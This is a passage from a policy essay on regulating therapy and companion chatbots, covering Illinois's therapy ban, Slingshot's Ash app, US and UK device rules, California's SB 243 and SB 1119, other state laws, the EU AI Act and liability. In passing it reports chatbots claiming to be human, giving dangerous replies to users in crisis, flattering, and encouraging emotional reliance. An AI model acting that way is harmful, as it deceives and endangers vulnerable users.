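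### What Illinois forbids and allows

The governor of Illinois signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act on 1 August 2025. Under its central rule, no person or company may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, according to the official summary of the bill as introduced, Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025).

Illinois law bars AI from providing mental health services directly or making therapeutic decisions, according to Open Minds' *Illinois House Bill 1806 Wellness & Oversight For Psychological Resources Act*. Licensed professionals can still use AI for administrative and supplementary support. For example, a therapist could have software schedule appointments but not let a chatbot run the sessions. The stated purpose of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* also includes respecting access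 to community and faith-based support.

Slingshot responded by blocking Ash in Illinois. People who downloaded the app saw a message urging them to email their legislators about "misguided legislation", as Fortune (2025) reported.

Whether the rules apply to a chatbot depends largely on what counts as offering therapy. A general chatbot may comfort someone through a divorce, but its maker can argue that it never offered therapy. Makers of specialised apps can try a similar defence. Fortune quotes Stephan, who speaks for another mental health app, as saying "we're not diagnosing". If the wording a company uses decides whether the rules apply, it could stay within the law by changing its advertisements without changing the model.

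### Wellness product or medical device

Whether a product is legally a medical device depends on its intended purpose, regardless of who conducts the therapy. In the UK, medical devices include software that its maker intends to diagnose, prevent, monitor, treat or alleviate disease. US law is similar and excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease. An app that suggests an evening walk after a stressful day is a wellness product, but it becomes a medical device if the same conversation is offered as a treatment for depression.

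Ash is close to that line. In slides on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) website, Slingshot AI calls it a "consumer wellbeing app" for daily struggles such as stress and relationships. But the company promised a "therapeutic journey" in its launch announcement, and Hull and colleagues judged Ash by its users' depression and anxiety scores. A company can study an illness without claiming to treat it, but the more Slingshot AI promotes such results, the harder it is to maintain that Ash is only for wellness.

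Aguilar (2026) writes in *FDA clears AI to detect 14 conditions from CT. What's next?* that the UK leaves "little wiggle room" for this argument. In January 2026 Slingshot told British users that it was withdrawing Ash over concerns that the chatbot broke the rules. Coder, a vice president of the Society for Digital Mental Health, writes that the company had spent months talking to regulators. She blames the withdrawal on regulatory ambiguity and says there was no safety failure.

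Many wellbeing apps remain on sale in Britain. According to Particle.news, the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, warns that such apps may not have undergone the checks required of a medical device.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. Its agenda covered the devices' benefits and risks, the evidence a maker should provide before approval, and monitoring afterwards. The committee only advises the agency. According to Coder's 2026 slides, the FDA has not yet cleared any such device.

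Approval can be too expensive for a small company. Woebot Health shut down its therapy chatbot in mid-2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting FDA requirements (Aguilar, 2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*).

Since then, US and UK regulation has diverged further. In January 2026 the FDA expanded the range of digital health tools it chooses not to enforce its rules on, according to Coder. The MHRA (2026) is instead setting up a scheme in which companies can test ways of managing AI risks with the regulator. It is also helping to write a standard for clinical evidence that covers control groups and follow-up. Under such a standard, Slingshot would probably need a controlled trial of Ash.

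### "ChatGPT – or nothing"

Slingshot complains that these rules remove the tools built for mental health and leave general chatbots in place. Coder quotes its head of research, Caitlin Stamatis, as saying that the reality for many people is "ChatGPT – or nothing". Independent researchers have described part of this problem. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support, and observed that nobody had designed or governed these systems as care.

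The most direct evidence is *Generic AI or Nothing*, a survey of 393 British adults who had used a wellbeing app in the 90 days before it was withdrawn in January 2026. Coder's slides identify the app as Ash. Asked about their main source of support since then, 27% named general AI tools, 26% had none, and 13% had moved to professional care. Sixty percent felt their access to support had worsened.

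These figures show where users went but not whether they were worse off. Let *a*, *g* and *c* be the average benefits of Ash, a general chatbot and professional care, each compared with no support, and let *o* be the benefit of whatever the remaining 34% used. After the withdrawal, the average former user gets

0.27*g* + 0.13*c* + 0.34*o*.

The withdrawal harmed people if *a* is larger than this sum. Suppose professional care is worth 1, a general chatbot 0.4 and the other sources 0.2 (all invented figures). The sum is then about 0.31, so losing Ash hurts people if it was worth 0.4 and helps them if it was worth 0.2. No study has measured *a*, because none has compared Ash's users with similar people who didn't use it. The 13% could also rise as people reach the top of waiting lists.

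The complaint is also too sweeping about device rules. Pye (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* that OpenAI kept ChatGPT Health, which gives advice based on patients' records, out of the UK and EU until it could meet extra requirements. But ordinary ChatGPT remained available, and people can tell it the same things they told Ash.

### A person who can lose a licence

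Supporters of the Illinois law argue that therapy needs someone who can be held to account. State representative Barbara Hernandez compared AI therapists to people who pretend to have medical training and who "would rightfully face serious consequences" (Illinois House Democrats, 2025). Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* contrasts a therapist, who can lose their licence or face a malpractice claim for harming a patient, with an app, which can miss a teenager's crisis without anyone outside the company finding out. In Britain, the counselling association BACP also complains that AI tools lack "meaningful regulation and accountability".

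This is a good argument against leaving Ash unregulated. Injured users can sue a company, but Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how little money may be left for them. A licensing board can also stop a dangerous therapist before anyone proves in court what caused a patient's injury.

It is a weaker argument for a complete ban. Even if a licensed clinician supervised a chatbot, read its flagged conversations and answered for its mistakes, Illinois would still not allow the chatbot to conduct therapy. A ban also makes no one accountable for the general chatbots people use instead. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* proposes to close that gap by applying medical device regulation to any language model that acts like a therapist. The difficulty would be deciding when an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT becomes therapy.

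### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful study would be run by researchers with no stake in Slingshot and would randomly assign people with depression or anxiety to Ash, a general chatbot or a waiting list. If Ash clearly did better than the general chatbot, removing it would leave users with less effective help. If the two did about equally well, as ChatMind and ChatGPT did in Kuta and colleagues' small trial, Slingshot would lose its main argument for special treatment.

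No such trial could show whether one chatbot causes rare harms more often than the other. If one user in 10,000 were seriously injured with one chatbot and two in 10,000 with the other, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Regulators would have to rely on incident reports about all chatbots that people use for support, including general ones. The MHRA already invites the public to report problems with mental health apps through its Yellow Card scheme, but users may not think of ChatGPT as a mental health app.

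Researchers could also test this in Illinois by surveying people there and in neighbouring states about where they turn for help, and comparing the changes since August 2025. More visits to licensed therapists in Illinois would support the law, while a shift to general chatbots with no rise in visits would support Slingshot. The survey would need to focus on people who had used specialised apps, because the loss of one start-up's product would barely show in statewide figures.

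## Laws on companion chatbots and on those who adapt open models

The Illinois law that led Slingshot to block Ash applies to therapy, so it does not cover apps that offer only friendship or romance. By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Several of the 2026 bills were modelled largely on California's Senate Bill 243, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California bill on 13 October 2025.

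### Which chatbots SB 243 covers

California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) classes this as a capability-based definition. Because coverage depends on what the chatbot can do, the fact that Chai never marketed its app for mental health would not exempt it.

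A general assistant can therefore count as a companion chatbot. *Companion chatbots* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later California bill, includes ChatGPT and Gemini in this category because they speak in the first person, use emotional language and can recall earlier chats.

The statute excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. It also excludes some smart speakers, and video-game characters that can talk only about the game. A game character that can discuss self-harm with a player loses this exemption. It is less clear whether the statute covers a support tool that keeps no memory between sessions, because its maker could argue that it can't sustain a relationship.

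The duties apply to the "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. The law sets no minimum number of users and does not exempt free services.

### What an operator must do

If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator must display a clear notice that it is not. The operator also can't let the chatbot talk to anyone without maintaining a crisis protocol and publishing the details online. The protocol must prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service.

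Chai's 2023 warning would probably have met the statute's referral requirement, but Vice's reporters still got dangerous replies from the app. The statute also requires a protocol "for preventing" such content, and it is unclear whether one bad reply breaks the law or only shows that a lawful protocol failed.

SB 243 added three duties toward users the operator knows to be minors. The operator must tell them that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. These duties don't apply to a child who gave a false age unless the operator learns that the child is a minor.

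From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and describe their protocols. The office will publish the data. The referral totals will be hard to interpret because they don't show how many people in crisis an app missed. Suppose two apps each have 200 users in crisis (all these figures are invented). One detects 100 of them and raises no false alarms, so it reports 100 referrals. The other detects 180 but also flags 5,000 people who are in no danger, so it reports 5,180. The statute requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't say how accurate they must be.

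Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The minimum makes small claims worth bringing. The hardest step for a bereaved family would still be proving that the missing referral, or whatever else the operator failed to do, caused the injury.

### Adam's Law

California passed a second, much longer law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, and whose family is suing OpenAI. Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. According to the Assembly committee, Common Sense Media and OpenAI then jointly proposed a ballot measure, but dropped it after child-safety groups objected. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social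 media* that OpenAI supported the final law.

The text published by CalMatters (2026) no longer depends on what the operator knows about a user's age. Operators must determine users' ages, mainly from signals sent by the phone's operating system or app store, or give everyone the protections meant for children. For users under 18, the chatbot's long-term memory and push notifications are off by default, sessions are limited to one hour, and daily use is limited to two hours. Only a parent can change these settings.

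Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing any of 14 things with a child. These include claiming to be human or to have emotions, simulating romantic interest, flattering excessively, discouraging breaks, and "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support". An app can presumably still comfort a teenager who has failed an exam, but saying "you can always come to me first" might count as encouraging reliance.

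Under the enacted text, if a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the operator must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a helpline. Lecher reports that operators will have to alert parents, but the text makes this one of two options. If the operator knows from the conversations that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must tell a parent where practicable and keep the relevant chats for at least three years. Those records would help a family prove what the chatbot wrote, although the provision doesn't mention recording which model wrote it.

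The test before release is the most important part for developers who adapt open models. An operator that admits children must assess and reduce the risks of every new or "substantially modified" companion. Substantial modifications include any update that materially changes how the companion works or performs. Fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals would seem to qualify, even if it took little training. Independent auditors must check compliance by January 2029, or before the chatbot's first release if that is later, and then every two years.

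SB 1119 deletes SB 243's three duties towards known minors, and most of the replacements start on 1 July 2027. Because a Californian statute normally takes effect on the 1 January after it is enacted, this appears to leave six months in which neither the old duties nor most of the new ones apply. The crisis protocol for users of all ages remains in force.

### Twelve states and a second New York law

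All twelve state laws require disclosure and a crisis protocol, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Those of California, New York and Hawaii were already in force by September, and the other nine take effect in 2027. These six differ in ways that matter to a developer:

| State | Chatbots covered | Distinctive rule |
|---|---|---|
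| California (SB 243) | Able to sustain a relationship | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Washington | Able to sustain a relationship | The chatbot may not expressly claim to be human to any user |
| Oregon | Able to sustain a relationship | Further help, based on clinical best practice, for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts |
| Georgia | Able to sustain a relationship | Age estimates where minors risk access to sexually explicit features |
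| Colorado | Any that simulate human conversation | Age estimates, and escalation of repeated or severe signs of crisis |
| Connecticut | Any that simulate human conversation | No companion for minors if it is foreseeably capable of listed harms |

Lawyers don't fully agree on these groups. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, leave Connecticut out of the states with the broadest scope.

Connecticut's rule could be the strictest for companions built on language models. All ten models that Liao and colleagues tested sometimes behaved harmfully under pressure. The study's list of harms differs from Connecticut's, but if "capable of" in the rule means that a harmful reply is merely possible, few companions could lawfully accept minors.

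New York's 2025 law had no special protections for minors, but the state passed a second law on 28 October 2026. From January 2027, the new law prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features in companions for under-18s, including flattery, encouraging secrecy, and suggesting that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the attorney general can ask a court to shut down the chatbot and destroy data. Fines can reach $25,000 per violation. According to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, companies must offer more than one way of checking age, at least one of them without government identification, and delete the age data afterwards.

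Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told both reporters that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For example, "You handled that well" could be flattery or a fair remark. California's law is similarly unclear about excessive praise, but its risk assessments at least require the operator to look for problems before release. A ban on certain replies gives a start-up a reason to test its fine-tuned model but does not specify how to do so.

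### A companion that claims to be human

In November 2026, two Character.AI characters told Phillips that they were human. The company may not have broken SB 243 if a clear notice on the screen corrected the impression, because the statute requires the notice but does not forbid the claim. Washington's law will forbid the claim to all users, and the new California and New York laws will forbid it to children. Washington's rule is better for adults, because someone who asks a character directly and gets a false answer may well believe the character over a small label.

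Disclosure also has limits. Pierre already knew that Eliza was a chatbot, so a notice would have told him nothing new.

### The exemptions companies wanted

In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with the law Oregon had just passed. Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots inside another service. The bills also restricted lawsuits, in some cases allowing only the attorney general to sue, and narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a minor. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's bill at a hearing.

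Critics took the shared wording as a sign of coordination. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill, only a company that was consistent about what it wanted. He also objected that nobody can verify that a user is a minor without invading the user's privacy. That is a fair objection to age checks, but it doesn't justify exempting a chatbot because of the app it is part of.

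Arizona's governor vetoed that state's bill, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). NPR found that some laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the most popular chatbots. Such an exemption could cover Meta's characters, which run inside its other apps, while a two-person start-up with a stand-alone app would have to comply in full, even though using the larger company's product doesn't make lonely teenagers safer.

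The American Innovators Network told California's legislature that SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. The number of start-ups affected is hard to judge because, according to an analysis for the legislature, the number of operators in the state is unknown. The analysis cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps worldwide.

### The case for a general duty of care

A list of banned behaviours covers only the harms that legislators anticipated. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the policy analyst Allie Maloney argues that Congress should instead require developers and deployers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test for such harm and publish the results. No federal law currently requires such tests.

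American courts have long used a rough formula for reasonable care, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm it would remove and L the size of the loss. Suppose a guard model costs $50,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious injury from 3% to 1%, and a court values the injury at $5 million (all invented figures). Then P × L is 0.02 × $5 million, or $100,000, and the company should have paid for the guard.

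The formula may also explain why Maloney includes developers. Testing how well a model's refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning costs the original developer roughly the same whether ten companies or ten thousand build on it, so the benefit grows with every download. But the original developer can't know which characters others will create or whether their apps will include helpline numbers, so reasonable care would require different things of each party.

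The weakness of a general duty is that nobody has good figures for P, so a company might learn only from a jury, years later, that its precautions were inadequate. An earlier draft of California's SB 1119 combined the specific rules with a general duty to ensure that a companion posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors, but the summary of the enacted law no longer includes that duty. The duty was worth keeping because the specific rules tell a small company what to do and the general duty covers what they miss.

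### Who counts as an operator of an open model

A company that runs a fine-tuned Llama model in a companion app is clearly an operator. Eichen and Leong write that every state law places responsibility on whoever makes the bot available to users, regardless of the underlying model. The company is therefore responsible for the crisis protocol, even though Meta developed Llama.

A hobbyist who uploads a fine-tuned model to a public site probably isn't an operator under SB 243, because a file of weights has no conversational interface and a download repository isn't a platform for talking to the model. If the hobbyist puts up a free web page where anyone can chat with the model, they probably become an operator, with the same duties as a company. SB 1119 is a little less clear about uploads, since it covers anyone who makes a "companion chatbot" available and omits the word "platform". Someone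 who shares the weights bundled with a character, a memory and a ready-made chat program is much closer to that description.

The site that hosts the file is in a similar position. Storing weights doesn't seem to make it an operator, but many hosting sites also let visitors try a model in the browser. If a volunteer designs the chat page and the site's computers run it, it is unclear from the text whether the volunteer, the site or both make the chatbot available.

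Under SB 243, Meta can be the operator of its own characters, but releasing Llama does not by itself make it the operator of someone else's app. The law also preserves duties under other laws, so someone who falls outside its definition of operator can still face a negligence or product-liability claim.

The statute is hard to apply to offline apps. The maker of an app like EmoSApp could build in a helpline notice, but can't report how often the notice appeared if no data leaves the phone. When someone builds a companion chatbot for their own use, the only person who could count as its operator is the user.

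### What the EU requires of a companion

The European Union's AI Act regulates a chatbot separately from the model inside it. Under the Act, a company that develops a chatbot and offers it under its own name is the "provider" of an AI system, while an organisation that uses the system, such as a clinic that buys a chatbot, is a "deployer". The rules for deployers may therefore not be the ones that apply to a start-up offering its own chatbot.

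Since August 2026 providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. As in SB 243, the exception is open to dispute when a chatbot plays a fictional character. A user who knows that a chatbot playing Oscar Wilde is not Wilde may still be unsure whether another person is writing the replies.

The Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Regulators don't need to prove intent, because the ban covers a system's effect as well as its objective. It might apply to a companion that kept a 14-year-old awake night after night by pleading with them not to leave. It is harder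 to apply when the user is a lonely adult, because loneliness by itself is not a listed vulnerability.

The Digital Omnibus amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay affects some therapy tools that count as medical devices. An ordinary companion chatbot is not high-risk merely because people confide in it. The Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability has applied since February 2025.

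### When fine-tuning makes a new model provider

The Act places further duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained the model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties then cover only the modification.

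Training a language model takes roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens processed. Each token costs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct the weights. For a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of the smallest Llama 3.1, this gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³.

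Now suppose a start-up fine-tunes the model on 16,000 counselling exchanges averaging 500 tokens each, and goes through them three times. That makes 24 million tokens, and

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (24 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁸.

The ratio is 1.6 in a million. The start-up would need about 208,000 times as many tokens, or 5 trillion, to reach a third. LoRA uses even less computing power because it doesn't calculate corrections for the fixed weights.

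Much larger projects also fall below the threshold. Slingshot's 900,000 hours of therapy transcripts would come to roughly 11 billion tokens at ordinary speaking speed. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so one pass through the transcripts would add 0.03% to that total. No fine-tuned support chatbot in ordinary use is likely to exceed the threshold.

The Commission's threshold determines who must document a general-purpose model, which thousands of hobbyists could not usefully do for Llama. It would be absurd as a measure of risk. Ibrahim and colleagues made models markedly less accurate by training them on only 3,667 warm replies, and Qi and colleagues weakened a model's refusals with a single pass of training on harmless instructions. California's test of whether an update materially changes the chatbot is much better suited to catching such effects. A start-up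 below the threshold still has its duties as the provider of the chatbot. The threshold is only guidance, so the Commission can change it without new legislation.

### Relief for open models

Providers of open models are exempt from two of the documentation duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model and the provider publishes the weights and certain technical information. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

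The exemption covers the duty to give technical information to companies that build on the model. A start-up that chooses a fully open model may therefore have less right to know about the model's limits than one that chooses a closed model. Llama probably doesn't qualify as open in this sense, because Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and the Commission's guidelines rule out restrictions based on the number of users.

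These are the likely positions of the four actors under both laws:

| Actor | California's SB 243 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Company running a fine-tuned Llama | Operator | Provider of the chatbot, but not normally of the model |
| Hobbyist who uploads the weights | Probably not covered, unless they also offer a public chat page | Probably not covered, unless the upload is part of a commercial activity |
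| Site that hosts the file | Probably not covered for storage; unclear for chat pages | Few duties for storage; unclear for chat pages |
| Original developer | Covered only for its own chatbots | Provider of the general-purpose model |

The Act generally exempts AI systems released under open licences, but the disclosure rule and the ban on exploiting vulnerability still apply to them. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting site in the EU must also act on reports of illegal content or risk liability.

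### Italy's fine on Replika's maker

In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, €5 million under data protection law, the best-known European penalty against a companion app. In February 2023 the authority had ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data at that time, had not adequately explained its practices, and had no age check although it claimed to exclude minors. Luka later added age checks, but the authority found them deficient.

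None of these findings depended on Replika's base model, which has changed several times, and the authority did not have to prove that Replika had harmed anyone. Missing age checks are far easier to prove than the cause of a teenager's breakdown, so data protection law is a practical tool against careless companies. It does little about a companion chatbot that handles data properly but gives dangerous advice.

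This law applies to whoever decides why and how to process personal data, which for a companion app is normally the company running it. Meta never sees users' chats with someone else's fine-tuned Llama. A person who runs such a model at home for private use is exempt.

### Licences and who can enforce them

The developer of an open model can also set conditions through its licence. Meta's policy for Llama 3.1 forbids using the model to promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to practise a health profession without authorisation, or to present its output as written by a human. It also requires those who build on the model to tell users of any known dangers. A companion chatbot built on Llama 3.1 that claims to be a person may well break the policy.

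Only Meta can readily enforce the licence's terms. A user harmed by the app is not a party to the licence and usually can't sue under it. Meta can end the licence, after which the company must delete the model and stop using it, but Meta first has to find out what the company is doing and decide that acting is worth the trouble. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights that an automatic process produced. If it doesn't, Meta could rely only on contract in court, and the contract may not bind someone who got a copy from a third party.

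Many models have no such conditions. EleutherAI released GPT-J under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what people use the model for, so it could not have objected to Chai's companions under the licence. Mistral-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3 models use the same licence. A developer who finds Llama's terms inconvenient can download one of these instead.

### Who pays for a defective companion

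In the United States, Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI got as far as a ruling that she could bring product claims about the app's design. In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health. If a company refuses to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court will presume that the product was defective.

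The company that sells a companion app is liable as its manufacturer. Meta could also be liable if a defect in Llama made the app defective, because the directive covers components, but it would have a defence if the fault lay in the app's design. If fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals, Meta would blame the fine-tuning, and the injured person would need tests of the model from before and after it to rebut that argument. They could still claim the full amount from the app's maker without resolving that dispute.

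The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who uploads a fine-tuned model and earns nothing from it should not be liable under the directive. A company that puts the volunteer's model into a paid app is liable for the model's defects.
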